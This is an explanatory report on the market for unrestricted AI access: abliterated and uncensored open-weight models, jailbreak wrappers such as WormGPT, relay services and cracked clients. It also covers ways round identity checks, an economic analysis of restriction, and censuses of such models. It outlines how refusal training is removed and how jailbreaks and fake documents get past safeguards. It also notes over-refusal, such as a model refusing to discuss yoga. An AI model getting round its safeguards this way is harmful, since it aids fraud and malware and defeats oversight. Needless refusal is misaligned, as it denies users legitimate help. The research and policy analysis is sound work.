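# The Market for Unrestricted AI Models and How Criminals Exploit It

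## What is restricted, and what is sold in its place

In the market for unrestricted AI models, people sell or give away ways of using AI that the companies behind it have tried to block. They upload altered models that rarely refuse anything, rent out services that trick ordinary chatbots, resell accounts in countries where the official product isn't available, and share pirated apps. Much of this is done openly and legally. Criminals run other parts, and some of them make money by cheating or robbing their customers.

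A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. In training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a huge body of human writing. To turn the model into a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude, the developer trains it further on conversations. This includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. If asked how to make explosives from household items, a popular chatbot will most likely reply that this is illegal, harmful or against policy. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, some harmful requests still get through, while users complain about refusals of harmless ones.

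How firmly a model's refusals hold depends a good deal on who has its weights. A hosted model runs on the company's own servers, so the company can log or filter exchanges and close a user's account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, alter them, and run the model offline on their own computer. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released such models. Once the weights are out, the developer can't see what people ask the model and can't take it back. NPR, citing the International AI Safety Report, put open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced hosted ones.

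Software developers mostly reach hosted models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use it, so if a thief copies a firm's key, the firm pays for the thief's usage until somebody notices. This makes keys worth stealing and reselling.

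### Content, persons and price

A company can turn people away because of what they ask, who they are, or what they can pay. The word "restricted" can describe all three cases, but the person turned away wants something different in each.

AI models restrict content by refusing requests. Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models* reproduces an example from the training data of an early open-weight model. The user asks the assistant to solve a word puzzle by playing a spy and hiding the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success. In the sample answer, the assistant declines, saying that an AI assistant can't help with espionage. People who keep getting replies like that already have an account, as do novelists writing murderous villains, and people who really want to build a bomb may have one too, but they all lack a model that will answer.

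Restrictions on persons are based on country, company ownership, age or identity. The usual example is Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, considers its blocking by country the most rigorous. Signing up requires a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company with majority owners in unsupported places such as China, wherever that company operates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic was worried foreign subsidiaries could obtain its technology and use it for military purposes. In April 2026 it introduced identity checks for selected users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. A privacy policy in force since July lets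 the company check age or identity on personal plans, though Techzine (2026) noted that Anthropic doesn't explain in what circumstances. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that updated rules from 12 November again restrict access by both location and ownership.

The restrictions are less clear in practice than in the published rules. In October 2026, users complained that Anthropic had banned them right after they uploaded a Russian passport. One was a paying customer living in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) pointed out that the published policy lists regions and doesn't mention citizenship, and that some people with Chinese passports had passed the check. Anthropic had not commented, so it is not known whether the passports caused the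 bans.

Governments also restrict access to AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and that the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. The government began to relax the ban two weeks later.

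People barred because of their country or passport may not object to a model's refusals. They want the ordinary model but lack an account in an acceptable name.

Price shuts out others. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies typically price access to the best models for business customers, which can put it beyond the reach of students and individual researchers. Someone who can't afford the official price wants the same product for less. A developer may also publish a model's weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though nothing in the file enforces the ban. Many people face more than one of these restrictions. A student in Shanghai may be short of money and also in a country without official access, and Qian describes middlemen who offer such customers Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

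### Four goods

An **uncensored model** is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it rarely or never refuses. Users download it, usually for free, from a model hub (a public site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face) and run it on their own computers, where nobody else sees their prompts or can switch the model off. They have to trust the uploader, who may not be the person who altered the model, because hubs also carry repackaged copies that someone else has converted to a smaller or easier-to-use format. Running the model also means running code, because the weights are only numbers that a program has to load, and the download can include scripts of its own.

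Customers can also rent access to these models. One firm advertises uncensored models through an ordinary API to security testers and defense contractors, on a page titled *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. Customers don't need to run anything extra on their own computers. The firm promises not to keep prompts by default, but customers can't verify this.

A **jailbreak wrapper** passes each request to an ordinary commercial model after adding a jailbreak, which is text designed to get the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The buyer gets a chat window and must trust an operator, often an anonymous one, who can read every request, including any that concern a crime. The buyer also can't easily tell whether the service uses a special model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined WormGPT 4, a criminal AI service (a chatbot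 or tool advertised to criminals, whatever model it uses). Its developers would neither confirm nor deny that they relied on jailbreaks.

Most of these services run on a website or in the messaging app Telegram, so buyers don't need to install new software. An exception is KawaiiGPT, a free tool that its promoters insist is a custom model and not just a jailbreak. Users set it up on their own machines, which Unit 42 found took under five minutes, so they have to trust the code as well as the operator.

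A **relay service** sells access to another company's model through its own server. Chinese developers call it a transfer station, and Zhang and colleagues call it a shadow API. The customer pays the relay, often through WeChat or Alipay, and the relay forwards each request under an account it controls. To the company that runs the model, the request appears to come from the relay.

Many legitimate intermediaries also forward requests. OpenRouter, for instance, gives developers one connection to many models and discloses where it sends their traffic. Zhang and colleagues counted a service as a shadow API only if it got around regional limits, sold access through its own keys or credits, and did not publicly document its route to the model. Customers of such a service have to trust the operator to supply the advertised model and to keep their prompts and replies private, since all of them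 pass through its server.

A relay doesn't need to install anything on the customer's computer. However, some customers use coding agents, which are AI tools that edit files and run commands according to the model's replies. The relay sits between the agent and the model, so its operator can change those replies before they reach the agent.

A **cracked client** is an altered or fake version of an AI application that promises paid features for little or nothing. The buyer runs a stranger's program with whatever access to files and passwords the computer allows. A cracked photo editor can work because all the editing code is on the disk, but a cracked app for a hosted model still has to get its answers from the company's servers, which require a paying account. So the app either uses someone else's account, connects to a different model, or doesn't do what it promises.

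### Who gets hurt

Most public worry is about buyers using unrestricted models to harm others, which refusal training is meant to prevent. When the security firm SlashNext tried the original WormGPT in 2023, it wrote a persuasive email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack.

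The seller can also harm the buyer. A relay can charge for an expensive model and quietly supply a cheap one. It can also keep the buyer's prompts, and Chinese developers say that some operators sell them, though Qian could not verify how widely or to whom. A download can carry an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, session cookies, keys and wallets from a computer. Alexander Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* ("Claude's passport control has bred a strange business"), describes Chinese-language forums where users warn each other that the sites generating the fake documents people buy to get past identity checks may be collecting customers' photographs.

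Some of the people affected neither buy nor sell access. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, summarizes Matt Lenhard's investigation into where relays get their cheap supply. The sources include free trials, companies' unprotected customer-support bots and, sometimes, stolen credit cards. The bot's owner or the cardholder then pays for a stranger's AI use. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person, and warns that a recruit's face can later be used to open a fraudulent bank account, which the recruit would then have to explain.

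The evidence for a recent story of this kind is much weaker. A viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote described a 1,500-kilometer motorcycle trip from Bali to Sumatra to offer villagers cash for verifying Claude accounts. A Hong Kong outlet found advertisements for accounts in Indonesians' names, priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan, but Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed a completed deal connected with the post.

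A single purchase can involve all of these problems. Somebody could buy relay access that is paid for with a stolen card, then use the model to write phishing emails while the operator copies every prompt. Better refusals would help only with the phishing emails.

### Legal, gray and criminal

Uncensored models are mostly at the lawful end of the market. After a demonstration for members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles spoke of software available on "kind of the black market". NPR corrected him, noting that people download the models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, which are not black markets. Security researchers use these models, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Hosts still set their own limits. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face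 took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of other altered models stayed up.

Relay services belong to the gray market, meaning trade that breaks a company's terms or sits in legal doubt. The official terms forbid reselling API keys, and a customer caught doing so can lose the account. Chinese rules also make it illegal to offer an AI service without a filing and a security assessment, but Qian finds that most relays skip these steps without punishment, and that the risk grows with the size of the business. Jailbreaking a chatbot usually breaks the provider's terms too. If someone sells the jailbroken chatbot to fraudsters as a fraud tool, prosecutors could treat the sale as part of the fraud.

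Stolen cards, hijacked accounts, forged identity documents and malware are plainly criminal. A cracked client usually infringes copyright even when it is otherwise harmless. Buyers often can't tell whether the access they buy involves a crime, because access that a relay has assembled from free trials looks the same as access paid for with a stolen card. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud.

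### Early history

The trade in its present form goes back to 2023, when Hartford released uncensored versions of the open-weight models WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna, retrained on data without the refusals. He argued that no single company's values should bind everyone, and that a model on his own computer should do what he wants. In July of that year, a criminal chatbot called WormGPT went on sale. Daniel Kelley, a former hacker working with SlashNext, described it in Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023) as built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and allegedly trained on malware data. Its developer sold subscriptions but soon shut the project down, citing bad publicity, and copycats took up the name. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and traced refusal in each to a single internal signal. When the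 signal was suppressed, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. When it was added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found distinct signals for different kinds of refusal. Hobbyists took up the technique of suppressing refusal under the name abliteration, and free tools automated it. By May 2026 NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

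## The economic argument that restriction creates a dangerous market

The economic argument is that refusals are to blame for the rapid spread of abliterated models. When a chatbot refuses a request or a company blocks an account, the person still wants the answer, and some people go to unofficial sellers. They can't check what they get there and have nobody to complain to if it turns out to be fake or infected, so dishonest sellers do well. On this view, restriction pushes ordinary customers toward those sellers while doing little to stop determined criminals.

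Economists and lawyers developed the parts of this argument for other goods, including used cars, bootleg liquor, illegal drugs, stolen card numbers and pirated video games. Some parts apply to AI much better than others.

### Demand left over after a refusal

People dislike refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared reactions to different kinds of answer and found that people preferred full compliance whether their motives were harmless or harmful. But someone who dislikes a refusal won't necessarily go to a stranger for a better answer. They can also rephrase the question or forget about it.

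The July 2016 release of the phone game Pokémon Go is a clearer case of a restriction creating demand by itself. *Typhoid Mario* (Moshirnia, 2018), a law article about pirated games, describes how the game came out in some regions before others. Android users could skip the wait by downloading the app's file from somewhere else, and some of those files contained malware called DroidJack. The official app was free, so these users can't have been trying to save money.

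Moshirnia also gives a counterexample. Buyers of one bundle of games could name their own price, as low as one cent, but people still pirated it. One of them said he could afford the games and didn't really want them, but would download them to annoy the people scolding him.

Part of the AI market probably doesn't depend on restriction. Many people would buy access to Claude at a tenth of the official price even if Anthropic didn't block their country, and some would run a model at home for privacy even if chatbots never refused a request. Other users are the people refusals are meant to stop. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The count doesn't show how many of the other developers would have used an ordinary model if it had refused less.

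### How much demand moves to unofficial sellers

A ban makes a good more expensive or harder to get, so some buyers give up. Economists measure the response to higher prices with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by one percent.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, start with a competitive drug trade in which the price equals the sellers' costs. Enforcement raises those costs, because sellers spend money on hiding, lose shipments and sometimes go to prison. If ε is the elasticity and Δc is the percentage rise in costs, then for small changes:

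- change in quantity = ε × Δc
- change in total spending = (1 + ε) × Δc

Estimates of ε for drugs cluster around −0.5, although Becker and colleagues consider none of them reliable. At that value, a 10% rise in costs makes people buy about 5% less but spend about 5% more. Sellers who avoid arrest do especially well because the price has risen to cover the punishment of those who are caught.

A ban's effect can weaken over time, as it did when the US banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Because illegal sales went unrecorded, *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. It found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. If AI restrictions follow a similar path, a study done a month after a new restriction will greatly overstate its lasting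 effect.

Even so, a third of the drinking had apparently not come back. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) estimates that constitutional prohibition cut cirrhosis, a liver disease linked to heavy drinking, by about 10–20%. Thornton (1991), in a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls Prohibition a failure on all counts but accepts that drinking fell at first. He cites an estimate that people bought perhaps 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than before the First World War, and he thinks consumption would probably have passed its old level if the ban had continued. Miron and Zwiebel found that drinking was about the same just after repeal as just before it and returned to its old level only later, which doesn't fit that forecast very well. Because lifting the ban made so little immediate difference, it is also hard to credit the ban with all of the reduction.

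Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, was more skeptical, concluding that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggests that drinkers may not have cared much about the price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as a forbidden fruit, or that prices may have barely risen because illegal sellers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations. He finds some support in the data for the last explanation.

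That last explanation fits uncensored models well. Once someone has altered a model, copying it costs almost nothing, so refusals in the official version hardly raise the price of the unofficial one. The user's main difficulty is finding the model and running it. A relay service, by contrast, must replace each account that the company closes.

Some restrictions also hold for a while. Moshirnia describes how the copy-protection system Denuvo kept pirates out of the game Rise of the Tomb Raider for 193 days. He wants publishers to use strong protection during the first month of sales and then remove it, so that pirates have less time to crack a game and less reason to try afterward. Hosted models have a similar advantage as long as nobody steals the weights.

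Becker and colleagues also ask when a ban is worth having. Let P be what a buyer will pay for one more unit of the good, and V its value to society after subtracting any harm to others. Even if enforcement costs the government nothing, they find that cutting consumption a little from its free-market level pays only if

V/P < 1 + 1/ε.

With ε = −0.5, the right-hand side is −1, so the harm to others must be more than twice the benefit to the user to justify restriction. If demand is more responsive, at ε = −1.5, the right-hand side is one-third, and harm equal to two-thirds of the benefit is enough. Demand for a chatbot that will write a murder scene is probably more responsive to cost and trouble than demand for heroin, which makes restriction easier to justify. But most chatbot requests do others no harm, while help with a bomb could do others far more harm than it benefits the user, so the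 reasoning favors narrow restrictions over broad ones.

Becker and colleagues often prefer a tax on legal sales, because a tax raises the price without making sellers spend resources on hiding. But it is hard to see how anyone would tax only harmful prompts.

### Buyers who can't judge quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) set out to explain why a nearly new car sells for so much less than a new one. He argued that the owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't. Good and bad used cars therefore have to sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they tend to keep them.

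In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. This is true at any price, so nobody sells a car. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money buyers lose to cheats and the honest trade that never happens.

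He also listed remedies, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licenses. A brand helps because disappointed customers can stop buying from it. Unofficial AI sellers can't easily use these remedies. No authority licenses jailbreak wrappers, and when the original WormGPT closed, its developer could not realistically sue the copycats who used the name.

Bootleg liquor had the same problem. Thornton reports that deaths from poisoned liquor rose from 1,064 in 1920 to 4,154 in 1925, as amateurs made drink with no production standards. Some of the poison came from dangerous additives that the government required manufacturers to put in industrial alcohol, which bootleggers then used. Thornton also defends the "Iron Law of Prohibition", the writer Richard Cowan's name for the idea that tougher enforcement makes a banned substance stronger. Sellers preferred whiskey to beer because it held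 more alcohol in less space and so was easier to hide. Beer prices rose by more than 700%, compared with 270% for spirits. Bulk doesn't matter in the same way for a computer file, so this part of Thornton's argument has little relevance to AI, though his point about contamination has more.

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio checked whether chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools met each of Akerlof's conditions for a lemons market. A seller knows whether he has already sold the same number to other people, but the buyer doesn't. An honest seller can't prove his honesty, since anyone can alter a screenshot of a bank balance. Quality was low. In an earlier study, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that genuine numbers pass. The channel in that study also offered commands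 for testing cards, which its administrator seems to have used to steal them. A seller exposed as a cheat could return under a new nickname.

This theory fits AI goods only in part, because buyers can test whether they work more easily than whether they are safe. Someone who downloads an uncensored model can find out in a few minutes whether it refuses requests, but can't as easily tell whether a script that came with it has copied his passwords. A relay's customer sees good answers but doesn't see who else is reading the prompts. Someone selling a product that works but also steals can therefore keep customers for a long time, unlike the sellers of useless card numbers.

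Akerlof's model is a poor basis for arguing that restriction puts people in danger, because its buyers know the average quality of what is on sale and stay away for that reason. If people looking for cracked AI apps knew the odds just as well, many would also stay away, and the market would shrink without hurting them much. The market is dangerous only if its customers underestimate the risk or accept it.

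Moshirnia gives some reason to think they do. Pirates often switch off their antivirus software to install a cracked game, because it also flags harmless cracks, and many dismiss the warnings as anti-piracy propaganda. AI users may not be equally careless.

### What the cheats earn, and from whom

Criminals call a seller who takes the money and delivers nothing a "ripper", and Herley and Florêncio call the cost of dealing with such sellers the "ripper tax". They illustrate it with a card number that could yield $350 in fraud. If banks stop 90% of the fraud, the number is worth $35. If it sells for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money to make the risk worthwhile, then 35(1 − q) − 3.5 = 3.5, where q is the share of numbers that come from rippers, so q = 0.8. Out of 1,000 sales, the rippers collect $2,800 and the sellers who deliver collect $700.

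These numbers are only an illustration. Herley and Florêncio warn against estimating a market's size from its advertisements, and none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale.

Experienced criminals avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners they trust, and Herley and Florêncio think these gangs make most of the profit. This leaves open channels to newcomers, the people who cheat them, and sellers with goods they can't turn into cash themselves.

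Cheating by sellers endangers ordinary customers, but it also makes restricting AI models more effective against inexperienced criminals. A novice who pays for a hacking chatbot and gets nothing still has no replacement for the model that refused him. Cheating hinders skilled gangs less, because they can test their tools or alter an open-weight model themselves.

Outsiders can lose a lot even when criminals earn little. Herley and Florêncio cite a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,731.88. Other people had to store and filter all that mail.

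### Moshirnia's argument about takedowns

Moshirnia comes closest to making the whole argument, but about pirated games. He claims that shutting down file-sharing sites does little to reduce piracy but increases malware infections.

Pirates mostly share games through torrents, which let users download pieces of a file from each other, and they find the torrents on index sites. Someone about to run a stranger's program has little except reputation to judge it by. On an established site, he can read comments warning of malware, check the uploader's record, and rely on moderators and trusted members who try new files early and, on some sites, can delete bad ones. When the authorities close the site, users lose these protections. They move to sites where they don't know whom to trust, and scammers set up imitations of the closed site to catch them.

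He has good evidence that users move to other sites when one is closed. After the authorities closed KickassTorrents in July 2016, visits to The Pirate Bay rose by 67% and visits to ExtraTorrent doubled. He also points out that North American file-sharing grew by 44% between 2008 and 2013, during a run of takedowns. That is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how much file-sharing would have grown without the takedowns.

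There is even less evidence on infections. Moshirnia quotes people complaining that a suggested replacement for KickassTorrents led them to ransomware, but he has no infection rates from before and after a closure, and he acknowledges that the subject needs empirical study. Former KickassTorrents staff had a successor site running within months, so some of the lost reputation may have come back fairly soon. Criminals also faked reputation, using a tool called RAUM to make infected torrents look popular, and some of these torrents stayed up for more than 45 days. Moshirnia replies that a partial barrier is better than none. He also rejects the worry that safer piracy would mean more piracy, because pirates don't seem to weigh the risks very carefully.

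The parallel in AI would be a model hub that removed every uncensored model. On a hub, people can see who uploaded a file and what others have said about it, but they might see much less of that in a private chat group. Moshirnia's reasoning is a weaker argument against refusals or account bans, which don't destroy this information, although they may still send people to places that never had it.

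### Adding up the costs and benefits

Two quantities matter most for the balance. **Diversion** is the movement of ordinary users from an official service to an unofficial one because of a restriction. **Substitution** is a would-be misuser's success in finding a working alternative after a refusal. A simple formula puts them together:

**net benefit = M(1 − s)H − D·p·L − C − T**

M is the number of would-be misusers the restriction turns away, s is the share of them who find a substitute, and H is the harm each would do. D is the number of ordinary users the restriction diverts, p is the chance that each one's computer or accounts are compromised, and L is the loss when that happens. C is the value of the lawful use people lose, and T is the harm to third parties, such as a firm whose key is stolen and used by a relay. All of these have to cover the same period.

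In an example with invented numbers, M = 1,000, H = $5,000, D = 50,000, p = 0.02, L = $500, C = $400,000 and T = $100,000. The diverted users lose 50,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $500,000, and adding C and T brings total costs to $1,000,000. If s = 0.6, the restriction stops 400 misusers and prevents $2,000,000 of harm, for a net benefit of $1,000,000. If s = 0.9, it stops only 100 misusers and prevents $500,000 of harm, for a net loss of $500,000. The restriction breaks even at s = 0.8.

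The result is sensitive to other terms too. With s = 0.6, the benefit would disappear if p were 0.06 instead of 0.02. With s = 0.9, the restriction would have a net benefit of $4,000,000 if the average misuser did $50,000 of harm instead of $5,000. One misuser who could kill thousands of people would outweigh everything else in the sum, so a single average value of H is a poor guide for restrictions on the most dangerous requests.

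D should include only people who moved because of the restriction, not those who wanted a cheap or private model anyway. p should be the extra risk they run, since people who use official software also get infected. s can be partial, because a misuser may find a substitute that works half as well.

Each term calls for a different kind of study:

| Term | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|
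| M | The company's logs, with reviewers judging which refused requests were malicious |
| s | Tests in which people try to replace a refused service with a fixed budget and time limit, plus court records of what offenders used |
| H | Records of losses from crime, and trials comparing what people can do with and without the model |
| D | Counts of official and unofficial use before and after a restriction, compared with a similar group that it didn't affect |
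| p | Malware scans of downloads weighted by how many people use each one, and infection records from users' computers |
| L | Surveys of victims, and bank or insurance claims |
| C | Harmless prompts that reveal wrongful refusals, and surveys of what blocked users would pay for access |
| T | Bills from firms whose keys thieves used, and canary credentials, which are fake keys that alert researchers when someone uses them |

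The infection term, p, is easily confused with the share of a site's files that contain malware. If a tenth of the files are infected, p may be below 10% because most people download a few popular files that are clean, or because antivirus software stops some of the infected ones. If criminals have infected the most popular file, p could be much higher than 10%.

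## How many uncensored models there are, and how well they work

Someone who gets a refusal from a chatbot can look for an uncensored model on Hugging Face instead. The number and quality of these models affect whether that works, and therefore the substitution rate. Researchers have counted the models three times and got 8,608, 11,598 and 3,471. The totals differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

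### Three censuses

Nobody can test every model on Hugging Face. The site had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows at least ten minutes to install each one. At that rate, installing them all on one computer would take at least 13 years. All three censuses therefore depend on what uploaders write in a model's name, tags and description.

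Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for words like "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak", then filtered out image generators, speech models and the like. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (the pages and files that uploaders create for models) from 1,303 accounts, or about 0.4% of everything on the hub. This method is easy to repeat but crude. It misses altered models whose names give no sign of the change, and because "roleplay" was one of the search terms, it can also include models that refuse requests as often as any other.

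Lin and colleagues tried to find the models that a keyword search misses. They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets, and drew a graph linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. They labeled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as ordinary, then trained a classifier on these to label the rest, using each model's description and those of its neighbors in the graph. For instance, one model's page didn't mention refusals but listed a dataset known to contain harmful content, which suggested that the model was uncensored. As of July 2025, the classifier had labeled 11,598 models as uncensored. It matched about 99% of the researchers' labels, although those labels also came from tags, listings and descriptions.

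Their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody removed any. Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official model from the French company Mistral AI, is on the list because it was released without such safeguards. GPT-J, the 2021 model that reportedly powered the original WormGPT, is also on the list.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census by 10a Labs, counts 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges (models made by blending the weights of several others) and 178 datasets, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched with 55 terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything uploaded by 15 prolific accounts. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, 30% of which it discarded as irrelevant. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, so its error rate is unknown.

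| Census | Cutoff | Method | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keyword search | 8,608 repositories | Includes copies and some role-play models |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Graph of how models derive from each other | 11,598 models | Includes copies and official models that nobody altered |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keyword search, sorted by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Nobody checked the sorting |

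### Why the counts differ

Most of the gap between the counts disappears when copies are excluded. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of their 11,598 models were compressed versions of other models, which leaves 2,951. At least 4,609 of Sokhansanj's repositories contain files in GGUF, a format designed for home computers and commonly used by repackagers. Removing these repositories leaves about 4,000. The originals and merges in the 10a Labs census also total about 4,000.

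The match is partly luck, because the censuses cover different periods and some people upload an original model in GGUF format. Even 10a Labs counts repositories, so two people who each altered the same official model would add two to the total. Still, people had probably published a few thousand altered models by early 2026, with two or three times as many listings on the hub. NPR's figure of over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026 probably includes many copies, since 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals two months earlier, counting every method of alteration.

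Lin and colleagues searched five smaller platforms for the 11,598 models in their census and found 3,826 of them on at least one, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. None of the censuses covers private collections or files that people share directly.

Hugging Face had labeled only 1,916 of the models, or 16.52%, as "not for all audiences". Lin and colleagues treat that label as a sign that Hugging Face had found a breach of its content policy. They say the company relies on users to report models that break the policy and doesn't look for them itself.

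### From producer to application

Several parties usually handle an uncensored model before anyone chats with it. A producer alters an official model and uploads the result, a repackager makes smaller copies that run on ordinary computers, and a developer builds one of those copies into an application.

Repackagers mostly round a model's weights to make the file smaller. The most common model in Sokhansanj's census has about 8.1 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the file takes up about 16 gigabytes, and the model needs a good gaming graphics card to run. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 4 gigabytes, and an ordinary laptop can then run the model.

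10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models, 61% of whom had published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them, mradermacher, made 36%. It runs a semi-automated conversion service where users can request particular models, and they have opened about 3,000 discussions there. Another of the three converts almost any model, and only 6% of its output is uncensored. Only 24% of producers also repackage models, and 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and repackagers were coordinating.

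Sokhansanj found a similar concentration in downloads. According to the article's main text, the top five accounts had over 60% of them, and the top 20 had 86%. The summary instead attributes the 60% share to "the top 5% of providers". The main text must be right, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65 accounts, and their share would be at least 86%.

10a Labs argues that the copies make uncensored models very hard to remove. If the hub deletes an original, other accounts still have it, often in several formats. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other people repackaged the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average. The remaining originals average fewer than two copies, and some may have none, so popular models are much harder to remove than obscure ones.

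Production sped up in late 2025, when Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automatically alters models. Until then, altering a model took some knowledge of its inner workings. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

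Heretic accounts for only part of the increase. In November 2025, people used it to make 132 new originals, or 55.5% of that month's total. They made about 106 by other means, which is already more than the old average. In early 2026, Heretic's share was 54% of 338 new originals a month, leaving about 155 a month that weren't labeled as made with it. Some uploaders may have used Heretic without saying so, but production by other means probably grew too.

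Applications built on uncensored models began to multiply in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared. Developers started about 30 such projects a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program with its own library of ready-to-run models. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. Thirty percent of the projects use Hartford's Dolphin models, largely because Ollama offers them by default. These developers seem to care more about easy installation than a wide choice of models.

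Venice.ai, a company in the same chain, sells access to 144 models, some mainstream and some openly uncensored. It commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from Hartford. That version reportedly refuses 2.2% of the time, and hobbyists have made 73 repackaged copies of it. Venice.ai also sells access to a model altered with Heretic. Its basic uncensored model costs $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so price is hardly an obstacle. GitHub has 77 projects that use the company's API or the commissioned model, including at least one WormGPT clone. Such services may still be unusual. Sokhansanj looked through the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025 and found only one that was uncensored.

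### What the applications are for

GPT-5 classified 25% of the 1,643 applications in the 10a Labs survey as explicitly malicious, but this is one of the survey's weakest figures. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of erotic fiction. 10a Labs describes the other 75% as ambiguous, so it counts no application as harmless, even though 16% of the total are tools for processing documents.

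In a smaller survey by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most benign and only 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 offered "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, and one imitated Hitler. None was a hacking tool, whereas 10a Labs reports 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. The 10a Labs survey is much larger and was done later, after a period of fast growth, so the mix of projects may have changed. The difference may also come from the surveys' different definitions and judges, and nobody has run both methods on the same projects.

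Few of the projects seem to have many users. The 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of about seven each. A project with few stars could still belong to a capable criminal, who wouldn't need it to be popular.

Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models and classified 43 of them as malicious. Role-play was again the largest group, with 37 sites, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The sample was bound to lean toward role-play because the researchers had searched AI directories for uncensored services and included every site in two directories of erotic chatbots. Nearly half of the sites used a model commercially in violation of its license.

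### How often the models answer

Sokhansanj tested whether altered models had stopped refusing by giving 20 of them and five unaltered models the same 50 requests, which safety training or some country's law would discourage. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%.

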